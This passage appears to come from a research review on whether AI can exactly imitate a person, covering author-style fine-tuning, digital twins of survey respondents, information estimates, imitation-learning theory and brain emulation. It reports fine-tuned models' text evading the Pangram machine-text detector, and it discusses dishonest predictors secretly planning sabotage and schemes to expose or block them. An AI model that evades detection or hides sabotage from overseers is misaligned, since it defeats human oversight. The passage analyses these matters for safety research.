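At first the models had only the same instructions as the writers, with 20 sample extracts from the author's work. Readers with training in creative writing preferred the machine's version about 29% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages used in the test. Trained readers now preferred the machine's version 74% of the time, and general readers 80%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the same reversal among expert readers. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it as well as the quality of the result.

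Text from the fine-tuned models also mostly evaded Pangram, a detector of machine-written text. Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, but just 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. It flagged no human passages, so its distinguishing advantage fell from 0.97 to 0.03. The drop was partly because the fine-tuned models used fewer clichés. Training a model on an author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81.

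The amount an author had published made no difference to how well the model did. Judging by the costs, the collections ranged from just under one million to about eleven million tokens (words or pieces of words). So the study doesn't show what would happen with much less text, and most people have published far less than a million words.

These results show that a fine-tuned model can imitate an author's prose better than skilled human writers can, at least over a page or so, but not that it writes like the author. The human imitators had only extracts and a description of the style, while the model had trained on everything the author had published. Chakrabarty and colleagues also never asked readers to pick out the author's own passage from the imitations, so the model's imitations may still be easy to tell from the original.

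Pangram doesn't settle this either, because it tests whether a machine wrote the passage, not whether Atwood did. A program trained to recognise Atwood's prose, as chess programs have been trained to recognise individual players, might still distinguish the model's writing from hers. Even if it couldn't, the model would have matched only her published prose, which she had time to revise, and not how she talks, argues or answers her email.

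## Predicting one person's answers and choices

A survey question has only a few possible answers, so researchers can compare an imitation's answer with the person's own without needing a judge. Surveys also test whether the imitation captures what the person thinks, which a convincing writing style doesn't show. Most research of this kind uses a digital twin, a language model that receives data about one real person and answers questions as that person would.

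### Building and scoring a twin

Researchers usually interview people or have them fill in questionnaires, then put each person's transcript or answers into a model's input, without any further training. They add a question and an instruction to answer it as that person, and compare the reply with the person's own answer. For a fair test, they have to remove that answer from the input, and preferably the answer to any question with nearly the same wording.

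*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, on topics ranging from their life story to their views on race and policing. The average participant said about 6,500 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and attitudes, took a personality test, and played five games for money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview so that the researchers could measure their test-retest agreement.

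In November 2026 the researchers revised the paper and replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each predictor gave exactly the same answer as the person on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Predictor | Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Other survey answers | 69.3% |
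| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees | Other survey answers and demographics | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, not fine-tuned | Interview and other survey answers | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | Interview and other survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

The model's guesses were nine points more accurate with the interview than with demographics alone. Some of this gain came from answers that were already in the interview. The typical interview states the answer to about 10% of the questions, and states or implies the answer to 41%. For example, someone who mentions having been on disability for 17 years has effectively answered a question about whether they have a supervisor at work. Interviews reveal much less about attitudes, stating or implying the answer to only about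 a quarter of the questions on politics and morals. But even on questions where the interview gave no clear clue, twins built from interviews were about five points more accurate than twins built from demographics.

High accuracy didn't require a very capable model. Decision trees, a statistical method that can't process interview text, matched Opus after training on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, scored almost four points below Opus before fine-tuning on participants' answers and more than two points above it afterwards. In the chess and conversation studies, too, training on the right human data made up for less general ability. But the trees and the fine-tuned model had both learned from other people's answers to the same questions they were predicting, while Opus can make predictions for questions that nobody has answered yet.

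The twins also partly matched how people felt on one particular day. When the researchers scored the best Opus twins against the answers people gave two weeks later, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while the demographic twins' accuracy hardly changed. This is probably because a person's mood and way of reading the questions affect all the answers they give in one sitting, and a twin given some of those answers can reproduce that effect in the rest. On lasting opinions, the best Opus twins were therefore almost nine points behind the people themselves.

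Four of the researchers co-founded or own part of Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, but they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Where the 85% figure comes from

The best-known result in the 2024 version of the paper is that the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. The twins, which ran on GPT-4o, matched 68.85% of participants' answers, and participants matched 81.25% of their own. The 85% is the ratio of these two figures, not the share of answers the twins got right.

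This ratio also makes weak predictors look good. Predictions from demographics alone scored 71%, and random guessing would have scored about 33%. The interviews closed roughly half the gap between that 71% and the participants' own consistency.

The 2024 and 2026 results aren't directly comparable because Park and colleagues dropped 27 of the original 177 questions in the revision and now report plain accuracy instead of the ratio. Those 27 nearly repeated something the interviewer had asked, such as whether the participant was born in the United States. On all 177 questions, the new interview twins score 72.4%, so the newer model probably added three or four points.

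### Choices made for money

Detailed information about people didn't help the twins predict people's choices in the games. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to send to a stranger. The researchers triple the amount, and the stranger decides how much to send back. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average. The twins' predictions were off by 0.27 with only demographics and by 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everybody gives an error of 0.28.

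The twins were also poor at predicting which participants would be more generous than others. Within each game, their choices correlated with the participants' at an average of only 0.11. Participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44, which is about what exact copies would score. When sending money to a stranger, participants gave 68% of the sum on average and the twins gave 52%. The model gave 50% with no information about anybody, so the interviews barely changed how much it gave. Fine-tuning Qwen reduced the average error to 0.24, but the fine-tuned model achieved this by making nearly the same choice for everyone.

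No participant said in their interview how they would play, and Opus found a basis for inferring it in only about 5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that people's descriptions of their own values may not reveal how they act when money or reputation is at stake. They propose adding records of what people do.

Records of behaviour may not carry over well to new situations either. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built profiles from how people had played three kinds of game: contributing to a shared fund, bargaining, and choosing numbers strategically. The profiles helped a model predict play under new rules for the same kind of game, and one well-chosen trait worked about as well as a full profile. But when the model used profiles from one kind of game to predict play in another, its predictions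 were sometimes worse than with no profile. This is only indirect evidence about copying a person, because the researchers predicted how groups of new participants would behave and did not follow the same people from game to game.

### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result. The study used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. Twins had previously predicted answers held back from that dataset with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or how they felt about algorithms that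 screen job applicants, and put the same questions to twins based on GPT-4.1.

Accuracy here includes partial credit. If the person answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833, because it is off by one step out of a possible six.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
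| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given a person's answers to 500 questions were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than twins given 14 facts such as the person's age, income and religion. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins predict who will give higher answers than others. But a correlation of 0.20 is still low, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

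Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate how little control they feel they have over their lives, and answer 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, so each prediction is off by one. A model given their full histories might predict 3 and 5, which are also each off by one but are in the right order.

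Twins can also match a population's averages without predicting its individual members. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the averages unchanged. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies using Twin-2K-500. The twins could reproduce the average effects but gave little information about which individuals would differ from them. Averages are enough for many commercial uses, but copying a person requires predicting how that person differs from the average.

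### Why the two sets of results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when the studies are scored the same way. Park and colleagues' 72.8% counts only exact matches, while Peng and colleagues' similar figure of 0.748 gives partial credit. Random guesses score 0.629 on Peng and colleagues' scale, but only about 27% on the full set of survey questions Park and colleagues used.

Their correlations measured different things too. For the games, Park and colleagues first compared each person's five choices with the twin's five. A twin scores well on this if it hands over more money in the games where nearly everyone does. The revised paper's interview twins score 0.48 by that measure. Comparing different people within the same game, as Peng and colleagues would, gives 0.11.

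Using a newer model made less difference than one might expect. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they got their best correlation, 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with less randomness in its answers. In the 2024 interview study, even the older GPT-4o did much better when given more information about each person.

Accuracy probably depends most on how closely the information about a person relates to the question. When Opus predicted whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, its survey data included that person's opinion on sex before marriage for 14- to 16-year-olds. Peng and colleagues' twins mostly had personality test results and had to predict opinions about things like hiring software. The games similarly tested Park and colleagues' twins on behaviour that the interviews had barely covered, and in these tests the two research groups got similarly weak results.

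Familiar questions may also have made the predictions more accurate. Many people tend to keep whichever option is already selected for them. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this habit strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new experiment designed to test the same thing. The classic experiment appears in many textbooks and papers, so it was probably described in the model's training data. The General Social Survey is also widely published, although Americans' average answers would not reveal how one participant answers.

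With only demographics, Park and colleagues' twins had a flaw that Peng and colleagues had reported. They matched the person's answers only 61% of the time, but 75% of the time they matched the answers the model produces with no information about anyone. With interviews and surveys, they matched the person's answers 73% of the time and those model answers 64% of the time. So richer data can make a twin more like the person than like the underlying model, at least on questions related to the data.

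### What more answers add

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) measured how twins improve as they receive more data. It used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey that has questioned households since 1984. The researchers took 500 people from the 2023 round and gave three small open models each person's basic demographics and between zero and 728 of their answers. The twins then answered 183 other questions from the same survey.

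Giving the twins all 728 answers instead of demographics alone raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average, on a scale that gives partial credit for many questions. Most of this gain came between 182 and 546 answers. The last 182 added only about one point of accuracy and almost nothing to the correlation with people. By then, the answers seem to have contained little new information, whichever questions came last. Kinzinger and Hartmann got much the same curve when they added questions in random order as when they started with those on which people differ most.

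Longer interviews also brought diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text, equivalent to 24 minutes of interview, gave accuracy nearly seven points higher than demographics alone, and the other 96 minutes added just over two points.

The extra answers helped most where the person was unusual. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the third of questions where a model with no information about the person did worst, compared with 2.2 on the easiest third. When the models had the full set of answers, all three were more accurate with the original questions and answers than with written summaries. One participant had said that the statement "I get annoyed when others take my attention away" did not apply at all, the lowest of six possible answers, but a summary reduced this to saying that she doesn't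 get annoyed.

The best German twins reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59, about three times the correlation in the 19 new studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German data contain more information that distinguishes one person from another. The type of question probably helped as well. Most of the 183 questions were about topics such as migration, housing, work and income, and only seven were about attitudes, values and personality. Someone's employment history, for instance, is a much better predictor of their pension than of whether they would trust a stranger.

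### Twins that are too predictable

Digital twins with the same background disagree much less often than people with the same background. In their study of 14,000 Europeans, Suchecki and Florès found that a person's profile explained 19% of the variation in people's answers to attitude questions, but 70% of the variation in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

The twins' opinions were also more closely linked than real people's. Human answers to the 15 questions varied in nearly ten independent ways, but the twins' answers varied in only about five. If a twin supported immigration, its views on other subjects were easier to guess than a person's would be. The models seem to have relied on a few facts in each profile, especially the person's stated values. When Suchecki and Florès hid the most influential fact, the models relied on the next most influential one instead for 13 of the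 15 questions.

Park and colleagues' twins held attitudes that matched their politics more closely than real people's do, although interviews and surveys reduced the difference. The average correlation between attitudes and being liberal or conservative was 0.26 for people, 0.57 for twins with only demographics, and 0.38 for twins with interviews and surveys. A judge could use this to expose a copy of someone who votes conservative but disagrees with her party on several issues, because the copy would tend to agree with the party on them.

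The twins also overreacted to changes in their situation. Park and colleagues ran five experiments in which different participants saw different versions of a scenario, including one that tested whether people assign more blame for harm that seems intentional. Even for twins based on interviews and surveys, the effect was typically about five times as large as it was for people, relative to how much answers varied within each version. More than a third of the exaggeration came from the twins' answers being too similar to one another, and the rest came from larger differences between versions. An exact imitation has to respond to a change in circumstances by the right amount, which an accurate answer to a single version of a question doesn't test.

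### Models trained on human behaviour

A chatbot's training rewards it for being helpful, which may make it less like an ordinary person. Some researchers have therefore trained models specifically to predict what people do. The best known is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, fine-tuning also improved its predictions for people and tasks that were not in the training data.

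Chiron, a newer model, learns partly by filling in answers that its developers have removed from a person's records. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained and tested it on about 288,000 records of people from questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. It predicted individuals' answers correctly 50.4% of the time on average across 29 areas, compared with 39.3–41.8% for leading general models. This result can't be compared with the 75.2% in Park and colleagues' study, because the two studies used different questions and different information about each person.

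Chiron's lead is further evidence that greater general ability doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting people. But training a model on people in general may not help it much in predicting one person. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when built on Centaur instead of GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur's underlying model was older or the questions differed from those in its training. Na and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Centaur's developers, in which adding participants' demographics and questionnaire answers to a model's input did little to improve predictions of their individual responses across a broad set of experiments.

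### How close 75% is to an exact copy

People's test-retest agreement of 79.5% is roughly what an exact copy would score, but it is not the highest score possible. A program that always gives the person's most likely answer can do better, as in the earlier example of someone who says "yes" 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model's 75.2% may therefore be further from the maximum than a comparison with 79.5% suggests.

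How far the fine-tuned model falls short of the best possible prediction depends on how people's inconsistency is spread across questions. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a person gives her usual answer to each question 88.4% of the time. She will then agree with her earlier answers 79.5% of the time, and a program that always gives her usual answer will be right 88.4% of the time. If instead she never changes her answer on 59% of the questions and chooses at random between the two answers on the rest, her test-retest agreement will be the same, but no program could be expected to score above 79.5%. So the fine-tuned model could be about 4 to 13 points short.

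Even a twin that scored exactly 79.5% could be easy to tell from the person, because its answers may be too consistent. Park and colleagues ran their best Opus twins twice on the same questions and got the same answer 95% of the time, while the people gave the same answer only 80% of the time. If a judge who knew nothing about the target asked the same 150 questions two weeks apart, the typical person would repeat about 120 answers and the twin more than 140. The judge would occasionally be wrong, because some people are much steadier than average. Developers could make a twin change its answers more often, but to match the person, its answers would have to vary on the same questions as hers, and by the same amount.

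A high score on a questionnaire shows that a model has learned a good deal about someone's circumstances and opinions, which any copy of that person would need. It shows much less about what the model would do without a list of answers to choose from. The questions in the 2024 study had fewer than four options on average, whereas a researcher deciding how to respond to a flawed safety plan has to come up with the options herself. The closest tests of this so far are the money games and Peng and colleagues' new studies, where detailed knowledge of the person helped least.

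## How much data would fix a person's behaviour

A model soon learns less from each extra batch of a person's survey answers or messages. This may be because the records have become repetitive, or because the model needs information that no record contains. A rough estimate of how much there is to learn about a person, and how much of it is recorded, would help distinguish between these explanations.

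### How much there is to know

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words or music, then took tests minutes or days later. He allowed for lucky guesses by comparing the participants with people who had never seen the material, then divided the amount they had retained by the time they had spent learning it. They retained about two bits per second, whatever the material. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Over a lifetime that comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thinks the figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

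Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured behaviour instead of memory. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which makes the typist's output about 10 bits per second. Solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded and playing the computer game StarCraft professionally give similar figures. At this rate, someone active for 16 hours a day would produce about 6 × 10⁹ bits of behaviour in 30 years. Few people would get close, because they seldom need the full rate in everyday life. The rate is also uncertain, since the paper's examples range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects.

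Real archives are much smaller. Wellyanto and colleagues imitated an author whose archive holds 169,000 messages. At about seven words each, these contain some six million characters. At one bit per character, that is about six million bits, or roughly 10⁷, which is less than a megabyte. A person producing 10 bits of behaviour per second would produce that much in about ten waking days.

### Why the totals don't settle the matter

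The totals measure how much a person does or remembers, which can be very different from how much a learner must know to predict it. They therefore don't show that the archive holds a thousandth of what a copy needs. A million digits of π take up about 3.3 million bits, but a program a few lines long can produce all of them. A person's routines are similarly easy to describe, however long she keeps them up.

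An exact copy might also need more data than these totals suggest, because it must match what the person would have done if things had gone differently. Six billion bits would describe 30 years of her life only as it happened. Landauer (1988) noted a related limit in the title of a later paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. Knowing every fact a mathematician remembers wouldn't be enough to work out how she approaches a new problem.

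The figure for behaviour deliberately excludes differences that don't change the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. For example, pressing the same key slightly harder adds nothing because it doesn't change the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the researchers Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information a person processes.

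Estimates based on the brain's physical structure are far larger. Zheng and Meister calculate that describing the strength of every connection between neurons would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. They think a person needs only a tiny part of this, because someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire only 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) calls estimates of the brain's capacity "very disparate" and lists other places where the brain might store information, including changes in its wiring and in its DNA or RNA. These estimates are so far apart that nobody can say how many bits would specify a person.

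### What other people's data can supply

Much of what a copy has to know isn't specific to the person being copied. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an average adult speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits of English, nearly all of it word meanings. That is about twice as much information as the whole message archive contains. A learner that started from nothing would have to learn both English and everything about the person from those messages. A language model has already learned English from other people, along with what birthdays are and how people usually turn down an invitation.

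Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a model trained only to predict text as a mixture of many possible writers. When it reads a sample of someone's conversation, it gives more weight to the kinds of writer who would have produced that sample. Suppose a model knows only two kinds of writer, equally common, who sign off with "Cheers" 30% and 80% of the time. After three emails that all end in "Thanks", the chance that the writer is the first kind is

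0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98%.

The model now predicts "Cheers" 31% of the time. If the writer's true frequency is 30%, three emails were enough to get very close. But if it is 36%, and the training data included no such writer, the model will stay wrong until it learns the habit from her own emails.

Identifying a person takes far less information than describing her. About 33 bits are enough to single out one person among everybody alive, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. If a model already contained a full description of every living person, 33 well-chosen bits would be enough to select the right one. No model does, so it produces a blend of the most similar writers in its training data, much as Maia4All blends chess players. A short list of traits leaves even more about her unspecified. Kang and colleagues point out that a model run twice from the same few traits may invent contradictory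 details, because both versions fit the description.

### What only the target's data can supply

A learner has to get the remaining habits from the target's own records, which are an inefficient source. If someone ends 30% of her emails with "Cheers", each sign-off carries about 0.88 bits, so 100 emails contain 88 bits of sign-offs. But a learner that started with no idea how often she writes "Cheers" gets only about 3 bits of information about that frequency from them. The rest is chance, such as which emails happened to end in "Cheers". Ten thousand emails contain 8,800 bits of sign-offs and provide only about 6 bits about the habit.

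The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how good a copy the records allow. If a learner estimates one frequency from *n* messages, bad luck will leave it slightly off, and each message from the copy will give a judge about 1/(2*n*) nats of evidence on average. With *k* independent habits, the evidence is about

*k* / (2*n*) nats per message.

Suppose the person who wrote the 169,000 messages had 1,000 habits that a model couldn't learn from anyone else. Each message would provide about 0.003 nats of evidence against the copy, and the odds against it would reach 100 to 1 after about 1,600 messages, or 40 days at his usual rate. With 10,000 such habits, it would take about four days. Nobody knows how many he has. The calculation favours the copy because it assumes that the records show each habit many times and that the habits never change.

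Longer records of routine behaviour may add little. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, trained models on the purchases and app use of people on Alipay, a Chinese payment service. Models given the raw records improved little beyond about 60 days of history, because people mostly repeated what they had already done. Doubling the model from 0.2 to 0.4 billion parameters hardly helped either. Compressing each history into a short code allowed further gains, so the limit came partly from the method. The tasks were all commercial, such as finding likely customers for a product, but the pattern matches the diminishing returns in surveys.

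### What no record contains

Suppose the person being copied has memorised a random six-digit code, never written it down, and told it only to her sister. Her records would be the same whatever the code was, so a superintelligence working from them would have a one in a million chance of guessing it. If she would tell her sister the code when asked, her sister could expose the copy with that one question.

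A copy can pick a hidden mood at random because moods come and go, but this doesn't work for the code, which is the same every time. If the copy picks a code at random and sticks to it, it will almost certainly be wrong every time.

Any trace of the code could help recover it. If an old phone stored a hash of it, a computer could try all million codes in under a second, though a hash of a random 20-character password would be no practical help. Greater intelligence can get more out of faint traces, but it doesn't help when there are none. Many memories could be recovered only in part. If she has never mentioned a quarrel with her father, a perceptive learner might guess from how she writes about families that there was one, but not what either of them said.

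A copy that only does research may never need the code, but its behaviour in situations the target has never faced can matter a great deal. Suppose 10% of people whose records look like hers would abuse a position of great power and 90% never would. If nothing in the records separates the two groups, the best possible prediction is a 10% chance that she would abuse it. A copy that follows this prediction will abuse its position one time in ten, even if she never would and the learner made no mistake. More data about other people could help only if it revealed a difference between the groups that also shows in her records.

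People also change after their last record. If the target read a book in July that changed her mind about a research method, a copy based on records up to June will still hold her old view. Developers could aim to copy her as she was in June, which might be good enough if they trusted her then. But the copy must still learn from new experiences as she would have, and no record shows how she would react to a book she never read.

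Some of these gaps would close if developers could question her or perhaps scan her brain. Greater intelligence wouldn't close them, so a superintelligence may not be enough for exact imitation, even if one is required.

### Whether small errors compound

A copy also has to cope with the consequences of its own mistakes. If it calls a friend by the wrong name and the friend is confused, the copy must reply in a conversation the target would never have been in. It has no examples of such conversations, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

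In 2010 Ross and Bagnell worked out how much a copy's early mistakes can add to its later ones. Suppose a copy makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the person normally gets into, and a conversation lasts *T* steps. If mistakes had no effect on what came next, the copy would make *T*ε on average. If each mistake can lead to more, the upper limit on the average is *T*²ε. With ε at one in 1,000 and a conversation of 100 steps, a copy that recovers immediately makes 0.1 mistakes on average, and one that never recovers from its first mistake makes about 5. In a conversation twice as long, the averages are 0.2 and about 19.

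Ross and Bagnell also showed how to bring the limit back down to about *T*ε where recovery is possible. In methods that build on this, the learner acts, and the person then says what she would have done in the situations it reached. For a conversational copy, the developers would show the person the confused friend's message and ask for her reply.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that errors need not compound in this way even if the learner never queries the person. It analyses the usual penalty of −ln *p* at every step. The penalties over a conversation add up to −ln of the probability that the learner gave to the whole conversation. A learner that minimises the total therefore matches the probabilities of whole conversations, which already include the effects of earlier steps on later ones.

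Suppose the learner chooses among *N* possible rules of behaviour, one of which is the person's own, and has records of *n* separate conversations. Foster and colleagues prove that, except with probability δ,

*D*² ≤ 2 ln(*N*/δ) / *n*.

*D* is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the copy's probabilities for whole conversations are from the person's. The best possible judge's advantage over a whole conversation is at most *D*. The formula doesn't include the conversation's length, provided the learner uses the same rule throughout, as a language model does. Ross and Bagnell's result is still correct, because it starts from the error rate at single steps, which gives less information about the learner than its probabilities for whole conversations do.

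Foster and colleagues checked the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with trained programs as the experts. Longer tasks didn't need more demonstrations. Simplified tests with language gave a similar but less clear result.

For a whole person, though, the guarantee is weak. If each day counts as one long conversation, 30 years provide about 11,000 conversations. That is enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no judge could have an advantage above 0.1 over a day only if *N* is small enough for about 75 bits to single out one rule. If the target's peculiarities take a million bits to describe, the guarantee requires about 140 million days, or 380,000 years. A real learner could do far better, because one day can reveal many things about a person and the guarantee has to cover cases where it doesn't. But the theory doesn't guarantee that a lifetime of records is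 enough. It also assumes that the days are independent, while a person's behaviour on one day depends on what happened on earlier days.

Randomness in the person's behaviour makes the problem harder. If something can go wrong at every step, and developers want to keep the expected total damage below a fixed amount, the number of conversations they need can grow with the square of the conversation's length. If the person always does the same thing in the same situation, the number grows only in proportion to the length. Foster and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid the faster growth in general, even by questioning the person, which helps only with certain kinds of rule.

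### An imitator that can ask for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an imitator that runs continuously without restarting, can query the person at any point about what to do, and never stops learning. Most earlier theory assumed that the learner could start again after a failure.

The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the person and gives more weight to those that have predicted her best. At each step, it gives every action the lowest probability that any of the models with the most weight gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose.

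Suppose three leading models give "Cheers" probabilities of 25%, 30% and 40%, and "Thanks" the rest. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each word, so it writes "Cheers" 25% of the time and "Thanks" 60% of the time. It asks the person in the other 15%. As her answers bring the models' probabilities closer together, it asks less often.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the imitator will ask the person for help shrinks towards zero and that, with high probability, the imitator's behaviour approaches the person's. They also prove an upper limit on the imitator's probability of causing any event that would be very unlikely with the person in charge the whole time. This limit holds even at the start, when the imitator knows nothing about her. So if she would almost never cause a disaster, the imitator is unlikely to cause one while it learns.

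The proofs assume realizability, which means the person's true way of behaving is on the imitator's list of possible ones. The list could include every computer program that runs fast enough, but no computer could keep track of them all.

Cohen and colleagues' small example gives an idea of how much data an imitator might need. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, making four yes-or-no choices each time, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and choice, she says yes one third of the time, two thirds of the time or always. That makes about half a million possible agents, so 19 bits are enough to describe her. Over 20 runs, the imitator consulted her an average of about 487 times, or for roughly one recommendation in 25, and no client ever left. The imitator, which was deliberately cautious, asked about 25 questions for each bit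 needed to describe her.

The obvious way to fill gaps in the records is to ask the person being copied. When the leading models' predictions of the six-digit code differ, every code gets a probability near zero, and the imitator asks her. It would also ask her when it met a new kind of temptation, provided the models' predictions of her behaviour differed. But she has to be alive and willing to answer, and her answer has to match what she would really do. She also answers at human speed, so if thousands of fast copies work at once, each in situations she has never met, they may spend much of their time waiting for her.

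### Exposing a dishonest predictor

In 2018, Yudkowsky and Christiano assumed that some predictors could imitate a person very well, and disagreed about how many samples of real human behaviour it would take to find the ones that were secretly planning sabotage. Their dispute was therefore about whether a predictor could be trusted, not how much data it would need to learn a person's behaviour.

Yudkowsky was responding to a scheme he remembered Christiano describing. Developers would train a million predictors, varied enough for at least one to be honest. Wherever the predictions differed enough, the developers would check what a real person did and throw out the predictors that were wrong.

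Yudkowsky starts with the seven million samples needed to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against a predictor that moves a millionth of its probability to sabotage. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* doubles this to 14 million because, among a million predictors, about a thousand could gain a 1,000-to-1 lead over the rest through lucky bets, as some people would if a million bet on coin flips. He suspects that developers would need 14 million samples for every bad predictor, where each sample is a person thinking for a day, though he says he could be wrong.

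Christiano guessed that a fixed number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, and said that even needing a million people wouldn't be a dealbreaker. But a large government project could spread the work over many people only if the samples could come from any trustworthy person. An exact copy of one person requires samples from that person, and 14 million days of them would take about 38,000 years to collect.

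Cohen and colleagues' rule suggests a way to block sabotage without identifying the dishonest predictor. Suppose an honest predictor and a dishonest one are both among the leading models. The honest one gives a sabotaged message almost no probability, and the imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities, so it practically never sends that message. The dishonest predictor's only effect is to make the imitator ask the target to write about one message in a million. Of the quadrillion messages in Yudkowsky's example, she would have to write about seven million before the odds against the dishonest predictor reached 1,000 to 1. That is still a huge burden, but writing a message takes much less time than thinking for a day.

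This would also avoid another problem Yudkowsky raised, that comparing predictors seemed to require giant tables with a probability for every possible message. A program can instead draw one message from one predictor and look up the probability that each predictor gives to that message. It then divides the lowest of these probabilities by the one from the predictor that wrote the message. The program sends the message with the resulting probability, and otherwise asks the target.

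The method fails if none of the leading predictors is honest. If they all predict the same sabotage, they won't disagree about it, so the imitator won't ask. By 2018 Christiano had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors, partly because he thought a million might not be enough.

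## Copying the brain instead of learning the behaviour

The target's brain contains much that her records don't, including the six-digit code she told only to her sister. In whole brain emulation, engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to build a computer model of it, then run the model. An emulation could meet the same standard as an imitation, though it isn't strictly one because it doesn't learn from examples of her behaviour.

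Emulation is also the main challenge to the idea that copying a person requires superintelligence. Engineers might copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, just as anyone can copy a recording of a symphony without understanding the music.

### How much understanding a copy needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out the research and technology that emulating a brain would require. IEET's announcement of this roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008), described emulation as a formidable problem with a well-defined goal that extrapolations of existing technology might achieve.

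*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the processes that cause them, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent one, while an emulation could recall the memory or say that it had none.

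Programmers already do something similar with old video games. To run a game on a modern computer, they write a program that does exactly what the old console's processor did. They have to understand the processor but not the game. The builders of a brain emulation would have to know how neurons respond to signals and how they change, but not why this particular set of neurons is good at mathematics. If a scanner can read the brain's rules directly, nobody has to search for them, so Yudkowsky's third premise, that a learner must be able to find rules as complex as a brain, doesn't apply.

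A brain scan would collect a lot of data. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo whose rough estimates the writer made with help from the language model Claude, puts the brain at 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses (the connections between them). At about 100 bits per synapse, that comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or roughly two petabytes. That is nearly three billion times the size of the previous section's archive of 169,000 messages, which holds about six million bits.

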